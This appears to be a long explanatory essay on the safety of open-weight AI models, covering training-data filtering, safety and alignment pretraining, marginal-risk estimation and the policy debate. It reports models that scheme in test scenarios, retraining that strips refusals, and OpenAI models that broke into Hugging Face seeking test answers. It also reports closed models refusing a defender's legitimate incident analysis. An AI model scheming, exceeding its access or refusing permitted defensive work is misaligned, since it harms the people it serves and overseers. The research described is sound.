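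Retraining can also put the missing knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of retraining isn't much, because extra steps cost little, and they expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be, and one person who succeeded could share the resulting weights with everyone else.

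A fully open project that publishes both its data sources and its filter gives other people a way to find the material it removed. O'Brien's team withheld the removed documents as a precaution, but it published its filtering code, and the original web corpus is public. Keeping some of this private would reduce the risk but would also prevent outsiders from checking the filter.

The team tried to make relearning harder by adding biology texts with false information to the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and in several tests the models' scores on the target knowledge went up.

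Filters also remove a lot of harmless science. The terms on the list include "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", so an article about protecting pregnant women from Zika could easily be removed. In a test that mixed biology papers with web pages, only 44 per cent of the documents the search flagged were about the target subject. The share was probably lower in the actual corpus. With its threshold set at 0.5, the classifier removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42 per cent for the search alone. By the classifier's estimate, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter removed were harmless.

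This loss would barely show up on general tests, but it might affect a vaccine researcher. She might not notice it, because a model that lacks knowledge often gives a confident wrong answer where a model with safety training would openly refuse. O'Brien and colleagues regard better classifiers as an ordinary engineering problem, and there has been some progress. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents removes as much unwanted ability while preserving more of the wanted ability.

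*Deep Ignorance* used an English corpus, and a list of mostly English terms will miss much of the same science in Chinese or Russian. A multilingual project like Apertus would need filters that work in every language with a substantial scientific literature.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge in computer security than in biology. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw has to understand how an attacker would exploit it, and both learn this from the same articles. A novelist or an accountant can use a model that lacks knowledge of virology without noticing, but a model trained without descriptions of attacks would probably write less secure code, and programmers are among the heaviest users of language models. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

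Finally, a capable model might work out what the filter removed, just as a chemist can often reconstruct a forgotten step of a procedure from general principles. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred knowledge that was only scattered in pieces across their training data. The evidence on scale so far is more encouraging. In the token-level study, filtering became more effective as training used more computing power. At 1.8 billion parameters, it made learning the unwanted subject about 7,000 times less compute-efficient. But that is a small model, and the result doesn't show what happens in one that can reason through a long problem.

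Despite these limits, the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes careful selection and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. It also calls for shared filters against weapons-related content. A public effort could supply these filters without training a large model. Developers would have to adopt them before pretraining, so they would not help with models that are already public.

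### Adding material that teaches good conduct

Developers can also add text to the pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages, instead of only deleting them, to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used the score to decide how to treat it.

The team rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 as educational text. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a polite refusal with reasons. The team then turned these dialogues into articles about the moral questions involved.

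The team also inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe text so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm. When the model writes an answer, software can check how likely the marker is to come next in each candidate continuation and drop the half where it is most likely.

After ordinary safety training, all versions of the model resisted harmful requests well, but their resistance differed once the researchers retrained them on harmless school mathematics problems. The table shows attack success rates after this retraining. From the third row on, each version builds on the one above.

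| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| With moral education | 20.0% |
| With harm markers | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. The added material made its safety training much more durable without lowering its scores on standard tests. Markers helped far less when the team introduced them only after pretraining, and attacks still succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

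This is good evidence that pretraining can protect against accidental loss of safeguards, at least in a small model. It is much weaker evidence that pretraining can protect against deliberate attacks, because the retraining data contained nothing harmful. Anyone with the weights can also turn off the software that checks for the marker.

### Teaching a model how AI systems behave

SafeLM's added material mostly concerns harmful requests from people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied harm that a model might cause through its own choices. Pretraining data contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on such text might come to expect AI assistants to behave this way, and then do so itself.

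The team pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI. The first used ordinary data. For the second, the team removed about 9 per cent of the documents to filter out most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary data with about 1 per cent synthetic documents added, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

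The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Some questions were based on articles and others on textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the article questions, but the team wrote none for the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

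| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. It also persisted after post-training on data based on Olmo 3's. When asked in a system message to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

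Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The team couldn't afford to repeat its pretraining runs, so some of this drop may be due to chance.

Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the model made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time with the late examples, compared with 13.2 per cent with examples throughout. The last 1 per cent used one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The result on timing is the most useful one for a public effort, because a project could take a base model that somebody else has published and continue its training, which it can't do with filtering.

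The experiment has serious limits, which Tice and colleagues acknowledge. A model that picks the better of two written options may still act badly when it has tools and a long task. After post-training, the model whose training data depicted badly behaved AI unexpectedly chose badly less often than the ordinary model. Narrow retraining on harmful material also still caused bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, despite the good examples.

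### Why knowledge and attitudes respond differently

Filtering had worked for O'Brien and colleagues, but filtering out toxic text had sometimes made other models less safe. To investigate the difference, they tested two of Maini's models, one trained on ordinary pretraining data and one on data with harmful text filtered out. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of bad examples.

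Their explanation is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A model can't easily guess the result of a particular experiment if that result wasn't in its training data. But a model doesn't need such facts to be rude or willing to help a criminal.

Willingness to comply is especially hard to filter out because it is mostly ordinary helpfulness. When a model learns to answer questions about changing a tyre, it also learns the habit of answering that it needs to explain how to steal a car. A developer couldn't remove every example of that habit without ruining the assistant. But refusal requires the model to recognise a harmful request, and Maini and colleagues think their model trained only on safe documents did badly because it had never learned what harmful material looks like.

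The results on AI discourse don't fit this division perfectly, since removing text about AI did reduce bad choices. Perhaps that test partly measures knowledge, and a model trained on few stories about scheming machines may be less likely to predict that an AI assistant would scheme. Tice and colleagues still got much better results by adding text, and many of their examples of good behavior describe an AI that considers the harmful action before rejecting it.

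An attacker could probably also reverse good conduct taught in this way more easily than the effects of filtering, because writing examples of bad conduct takes no expertise, whereas writing the material on a missing branch of virology does.

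## Estimating how much risk an open release adds

No safeguard described so far is certain to hold once other people have the weights, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model has to ask what would happen if its safeguards failed. The answer depends partly on what people can already do without the model. If they can download an equally capable one today, publishing another may add very little risk.

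### Marginal risk and its baselines

The risk that a release adds is called its marginal risk. As a formula:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

- E[harm | release] is the expected harm over some period, such as the next two years, if the developer publishes the weights. Expected harm is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- E[harm | no release] is the expected harm over the same period if the developer keeps the weights private and people use whatever else is available. This is the baseline.

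*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines the marginal risk of deliberate misuse of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as web search. It covers seven kinds of misuse, from scams to biological weapons, and finds that most past studies did not clearly assess this marginal risk.

The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Suppose a new open model would raise their accuracy to 18 per cent. That is about 13 percentage points more than with search engines and textbooks, but only about 1 point more than with an equally unrestricted model that people can already download.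 If the only existing model is a closed one that blocks most such questions, the increase falls somewhere between the two, depending on how often people get past the blocks.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline without modern AI "pre-AI" and one that includes the riskiest models already available "post-AI". Developers' safety policies use the two inconsistently. A developer needs a post-AI baseline to learn what its own release would change, while a government needs a pre-AI one to learn whether AI has made terrorism easier. Many disagreements about open models come from people answering one of these questions with evidence about the other.

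Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before publishing the larger model in August 2025, the company asked whether a hostile group could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

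Wallace and colleagues played the hostile group. Their imagined attacker has expert staff and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with requests, which cut refusal rates to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

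The comparison models were three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI. In the biology tests, o3 ran without its refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it.

| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | one point ahead on one test, behind on three | level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
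| Biology, four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | about equal on average | about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Hacking puzzles and simulated networks | never ahead | not compared |

Computer security training achieved very little. Every model failed completely on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would attract attention.

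OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without advancing the frontier much, and this assessment contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison with open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, since the team didn't retrain the other models. But the team acknowledges that its training data was fairly small and its tools simple, so a determined group might have got more out of gpt-oss.

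The comparison with o3 understates the risk of an open release, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and close their accounts. An open model can therefore add risk even if it is somewhat weaker than the best closed one.

Marginal risk can be small even when a model knows a lot. One of the biology tests covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best models on this test, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The release added little risk partly because other open models were already close to that level.

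### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of tests.

The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, ordinary misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio. The last group of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. In each area, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

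Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. None of them found capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open-weight models allow. Where safeguards were the relevant question, none found Inkling's to be meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

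Finally, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions were also comparable to existing open models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

The assessment covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study, including harm to vulnerable users, and relies more on outsiders. But its worst case is milder, because Thinking Machines describes only training its models to stop refusing, while OpenAI also trained its models to be as capable as possible in dangerous fields. Thinking Machines also reports its results without scores, so readers can't tell how large a difference would have counted as material.

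More importantly, its main baseline was the open models available in 2026, which were considerably more capable than those of August 2025. A model that passes this comparison in 2026 could have failed it a year earlier. Thinking Machines recognises part of the problem. It says that finding a model doesn't advance the frontier is important but not sufficient. It also considered whether easy customisation or the ability to handle images and sound might make existing dangers easier to exploit.

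### Novices in a biology laboratory

Both assessments mostly measure what a model can do on tests. Harm also requires a person who can put the model's answers to use, and there is much less evidence about that.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus.

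The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) achieved. That difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

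This effect is much smaller than the one on the computer-based tasks, where novices' accuracy more than tripled. Laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences, which a beginner would have trouble noticing.

Sceptics of open-model risk can fairly cite this trial, but it doesn't support a strong conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were novices using mid-2025 models, and a trained biologist might benefit much more from the same advice. But the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory,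 which most would-be attackers would have to find or build.

The trial compares models with the internet, so it is only indirect evidence about the risk of an open release. With the classifiers off, participants had roughly the same access as people using an open model. An open model of similar ability would probably have helped them about as much. If the trial's models helped them very little, publishing such a model would have added little risk from people like them.

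### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best open models are far behind the best closed ones, publishing a model that closes the gap could add a great deal of risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap for computer security in July 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it matched two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models from Anthropic.

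| Open-weight model | Separate hacking tasks | Attacks on simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the network results because it had fewer network simulations than separate tasks, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

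The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An estimate of marginal risk should include cost, because an attacker can make many more attempts for the same money with a much cheaper model, even if it is no more capable than its rivals.

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures how well a model turns known web browser flaws into working attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

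Closed models probably improved very quickly in the spring, which would explain how a gap of only a few months can go with scores that differ by a factor of more than two. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and GLM-5.2 matched older models. AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

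The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than one year ahead of open models on prominent tests across fields. A gap in hacking ability is weak evidence about the gap in biology, so this general figure can't replace testing the ability that matters.

These gaps help show how much risk a release at the frontier would add. If an equally capable open model would have appeared in six months anyway, publishing one now mainly adds six months of exposure, before defenders have had time to prepare. This estimate is rough because, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns, the time between release dates differs from both the time a particular attacker would need to find a substitute and the time before an actual attack.

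### When ten small increases add up

The total risk from open releases can keep rising even if each release adds little to what is already out there, as developers often claim in its defence. Suppose each release raises the risk by 5 per cent over the level after the previous one. After ten releases, the risk is 63 per cent higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and after fifteen it has more than doubled.

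Each release becomes part of the next developer's baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge each open-weight release only against earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

A careless release can also raise the baseline all at once. If one company publishes a very capable model without safeguards, every later model of equal ability appears to add no risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies' safety policies referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its own safeguards after a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. They note that this would sound strange in aviation,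 where an airline could not persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had more fatal crashes.

A fixed baseline would show how much risk had built up across successive releases. If every developer compared its model with the technology available in 2023, for example, the tenth developer to release one would have to report the whole increase since then. Somebody would still have to decide how large an increase is acceptable and what should happen when a release would exceed that limit.

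The usual reply is that a developer isn't responsible for risk that already exists. If people can already download an equally capable model, keeping another one private protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. It would also be odd to blame the tenth developer for what the first nine did. This is a strong argument for judging each developer by the difference its own release makes.

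But the reply doesn't cover the new 5 per cent, which the tenth developer added itself. Because the total had grown by then, that increase equals nearly 8 per cent of the starting level.

Judging each developer separately can also leave most of a shared risk attributed to no one. The discussion below *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of three developers that each independently have an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.2 per cent, and it would still be 96 per cent if one developer stopped. Each can therefore truthfully say that it adds only about 3 percentage points. All three would have to stop to remove the danger, but a rule that considers only marginal risk gives none of them much reason to do so.

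The comparison with existing models also works less well for accidents. Williams and colleagues point out that the risk of bad health advice or harm to a user's mental health probably grows with the number of users. If a new open model reaches a million people who weren't using AI before, it may add a good deal of this risk even if it behaves exactly like existing models. Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone if one can do a step that the other can't.

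The reply therefore works best for a single developer whose model closely matches others in ability, cost and likely users. It is a poor basis for government policy, because a government can set the same rule for everyone and has to deal with the combined risk from all releases.

### What safety training contributes to the estimate

Testing a model only as released can badly understate its danger. On one biology test in the gpt-oss study, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining removed the refusals, it scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Worst-case estimates therefore assume that the attacker has removed the refusals, so better refusal training doesn't change them.

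An estimate of expected harm is different, because refusals still put off some casual misusers. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from a research centre on AI governance, breaks the risk into stages, beginning with the number of people who have both the intent and the resources and ending with the number who might die. Refusals mostly affect the early stages. With invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a serious attack:

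| Response to a refusal | People | Chance that each succeeds with the model's help | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 900 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 |
| Get past the refusals | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |

Refusal training stops nine people in ten but lowers the expected number of successful attacks by only about 8 per cent, from 0.109 to 0.1, because the people who give up are also the least likely to succeed. If causing harm took no skill, as with abusive messages, everyone would be about equally likely to succeed, and the same training would prevent 90 per cent of the harm.

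Safety training matters most for estimates of harm to ordinary users. To reduce the estimated risk of the most severe attacks, a safeguard has to limit what the model can do after attackers retrain it, as filtering the training data might.

### What evidence would settle a case

A useful assessment has to name a particular danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Kapoor and colleagues begin their six-step method with such a list. The assessor then describes the existing risk and defences, presents evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainty.

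A developer could improve on the gpt-oss study by retraining the best rival open models with the same data and tools. Outsiders can download those models and do the same, so an open-model baseline is much easier to check than a comparison with a competitor's closed model, whose safeguards are partly secret.

Test scores still have to be converted into estimates of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this by describing a complete crime, such as a ransomware attack on a small business, and estimating the risk first without AI and then with every attacker using it. A model's test result then matters only as far as it changes some step of the crime. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also asks reviewers to list the substitutes available to each group of people and to say which protections will be ready and when. A new ability to find software flaws,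 for example, is less dangerous if companies can fix the flaws before the weights become public.

A comparison made at release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later retraining can weaken a model's safeguards further, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It recommends measures including agreed triggers for new evaluations, which can reveal that a published model has become more dangerous than its developer thought.

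A trial like that of Hong and colleagues, with three groups, would give the most direct evidence. One group would use the internet alone, one the best existing open model, and one the new model with its refusals removed. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take about 320 people in each group, which would be expensive but possible. Detecting a rise of one-twentieth, from 6.6 to 6.9 per cent, would take about 90,000 people in each group, so no practical trial could detect a single step in the chain of small increases.

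## The case for open weights and the case for control

No practical trial can measure the risk that one more release adds, so people deciding about open weights also rely on general arguments about openness. American companies publicly debated open weights in July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July dozens of companies published a letter defending open weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later.

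### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 77 signatories when it appeared, according to the trade site PPC Land. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they offer mostly closed models. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as opposing open models. EleutherAI also signed, but Anthropic did not.

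The signatories ask the US government to give startups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once they are public and that modified versions are hard to trace.

In the reply, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open weights. He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead supports three measures: keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

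Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and both sides want targeted laws against the illegitimate kinds of distillation. But he rejects the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

They may also disagree about testing, though less openly. If testing were mandatory, an open-weight developer whose model failed would presumably have to keep the weights private. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". A test before release can demonstrate that a model has a dangerous ability, but nobody has been harmed at that point, so a signatory could support or oppose Amodei's rule without contradicting the letter.

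### Inspection and repair

The case for openness, as the signatories and other advocates make it, has four main premises:

1. Outsiders can inspect an open model, find its faults and repair them.
2. Defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use.
3. Open weights keep a few companies or countries from controlling AI.
4. A country that restricts releases can't stop developers elsewhere from publishing.

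Someone could doubt all the claimed benefits of openness and still oppose restriction because of the fourth premise.

The signatories support the first point by comparing models with open-source software, which many people check for faults. Safety research has benefited from public weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers understand how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open models directly. Much of the evidence on tamper resistance also comes from studying open models.

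The comparison with software works less well for repairs. A programmer who finds a bug can usually identify the faulty lines and change them, and an automatic update then reaches most users. Nobody can find a model's faults by reading its weights. Retraining may cause new faults, and the new version reaches only people who choose to replace the one they downloaded, which anyone who benefits from the fault will not do.

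Advocates can reply that closed models have the same faults and fewer people looking for them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's retraining service to undo a closed model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But researchers only need access to the weights to inspect a model, and a developer could give them that privately. This argument therefore supports public release only if vetting would exclude too many people who might find faults. That is plausible, because a company would probably give low priority to a doctoral student with an unusual idea and no famous supervisor.

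### Tools for defenders

The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. In computer security, defenders can fix a flaw if they find it before attackers do. Thinking Machines considers the overall effect of open weights uncertain, because the ability that helps defenders find and fix flaws also lets attackers exploit many unfixed systems.

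Defenders can also do better than equal access. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. It first gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations, which then had a better tool than attackers did. Security researchers cited in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report, say that companies using closed models to find flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones. Publishing the weights of such a model would end that advantage.

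But a small software project or a provincial hospital is unlikely to be among the trusted organisations. The argument for equal tools is strongest for defenders whom the big laboratories overlook or whose requests the laboratories' models refuse.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models when they gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest host of open models. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that the site might hold solutions to the test.

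Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, The Record reported. The team first used leading closed models. Fortune (2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reported that they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), and ran it on its own machines.

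The incident supports the claim that refusals can obstruct a defender's legitimate requests when time is short. It also supports the claim that running a model in-house has a security advantage over using a hosted one, since neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials in the logs had to leave Hugging Face. SC Media reported that the company advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident.

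The case gives much less support to the general claim that open weights favour defenders. The attackers were closed models run by their own developer, so the case provides no evidence about what criminals do with open ones. It does support the signatories' warning that closed models can fail in dangerous ways. But OpenAI's staff noticed the unusual activity, which they could not have done if the models had been running on a stranger's computer.

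GLM-5.2 also wasn't at the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute had rated its hacking ability as level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The investigators needed a competent model that would do the work, and one was already public. Their experience is a good reason to keep such models available, but it is little help in deciding whether developers should publish much stronger ones.

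Companies could also fix the refusals without publishing weights. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI afterwards brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives vetted organisations fewer restrictions. The analyst Shrenik Kothari told the news agency that laboratories should control who receives which capabilities instead of applying the same refusals to everyone. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, was more worried about the imbalance when safety rules restrict legitimate defenders but attackers still have capable models. Trusted access would reduce that imbalance for organisations that have it in time. Hugging Face got it after the attack, and even with it would have had to send the logs outside the company.

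### Who has power over AI

The signatories warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave customers dependent on a handful of suppliers. Most countries already depend on foreign suppliers. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, where companies rent out computing. Only 30 of those countries offered the chips used for AI. A ministry in one of the other countries can't train a large model, but it can download a small one and adapt it on ordinary servers.

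This gives the ministry only limited independence, because a foreign company still decides whether to publish the next version. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, describes American open releases as one-off events that nobody can plan around. Developers who want open weights increasingly start with Chinese models, whose makers must follow Beijing's content rules. Amodei's greatest fear, also about concentrated power, is that an authoritarian government will build the most capable models and use them for its army and police. Openness wouldn't remove that danger, because the government could use its models this way regardless of who else has weights.

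Most of the economic benefits in the letter don't require the most capable models. The signatories recommend using frontier models for frontier problems and efficient, specialised ones for everything else. Someone could accept that whole argument and still want to keep the few most dangerous models private.

Both sides have money at stake. Axios reports that critics of closer scrutiny of open models, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, have warned that it could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about Anthropic's proposals, though it finds the company's security concerns credible. But several signatories of the letter sell chips or rent out computers, and earn more when more people run open models. These interests are a good reason to check both sides' claims,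 but they don't show that either side is wrong.

### Releases in other countries

Gomes develops the fourth premise furthest, arguing that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where authorities see less of what they do. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite severe American restrictions on chip exports, and claimed that the model rivalled leading closed ones.

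The rest of the evidence is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled restricted chips worth at least $160 million and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but the first concerns hardware and the second concerns public AI tools in general, and neither measures what would happen if American developers stopped publishing capable weights.

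Foreign releases may also depend partly on what American companies allow. Amodei claims that distillation from American models helps Chinese developers stay within a few months of the frontier, and that without American chips they couldn't build more capable models than the US does. If he is right, restricting chips and distillation would slow some foreign open releases even without a rule about weights. A delay can be useful if defenders use the time.

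Gomes instead proposes building checks into AI chips. The chips would produce signed records of large training runs, and an international body would supervise the system, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Gomes acknowledges that existing chips would remain in use for years without these checks. The records would also cover only training runs above a set size, so they would miss the small runs that can remove a model's safeguards. Gomes criticises European law for the same gap, because these runs use too little computing to trigger its rules.

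The fourth premise is therefore good evidence against a national ban on its own, but weaker evidence against testing rules that several countries adopt together. Amodei thinks even China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would benefit too.

### What developers lose when they publish

Toh and Jain (2026) make the most systematic recent case for control in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They want open weights for teaching and much research, and would keep only the most capable models private. They argue that developers who publish such a model give up the ability to monitor its use and revoke access, which they would keep by hosting it.

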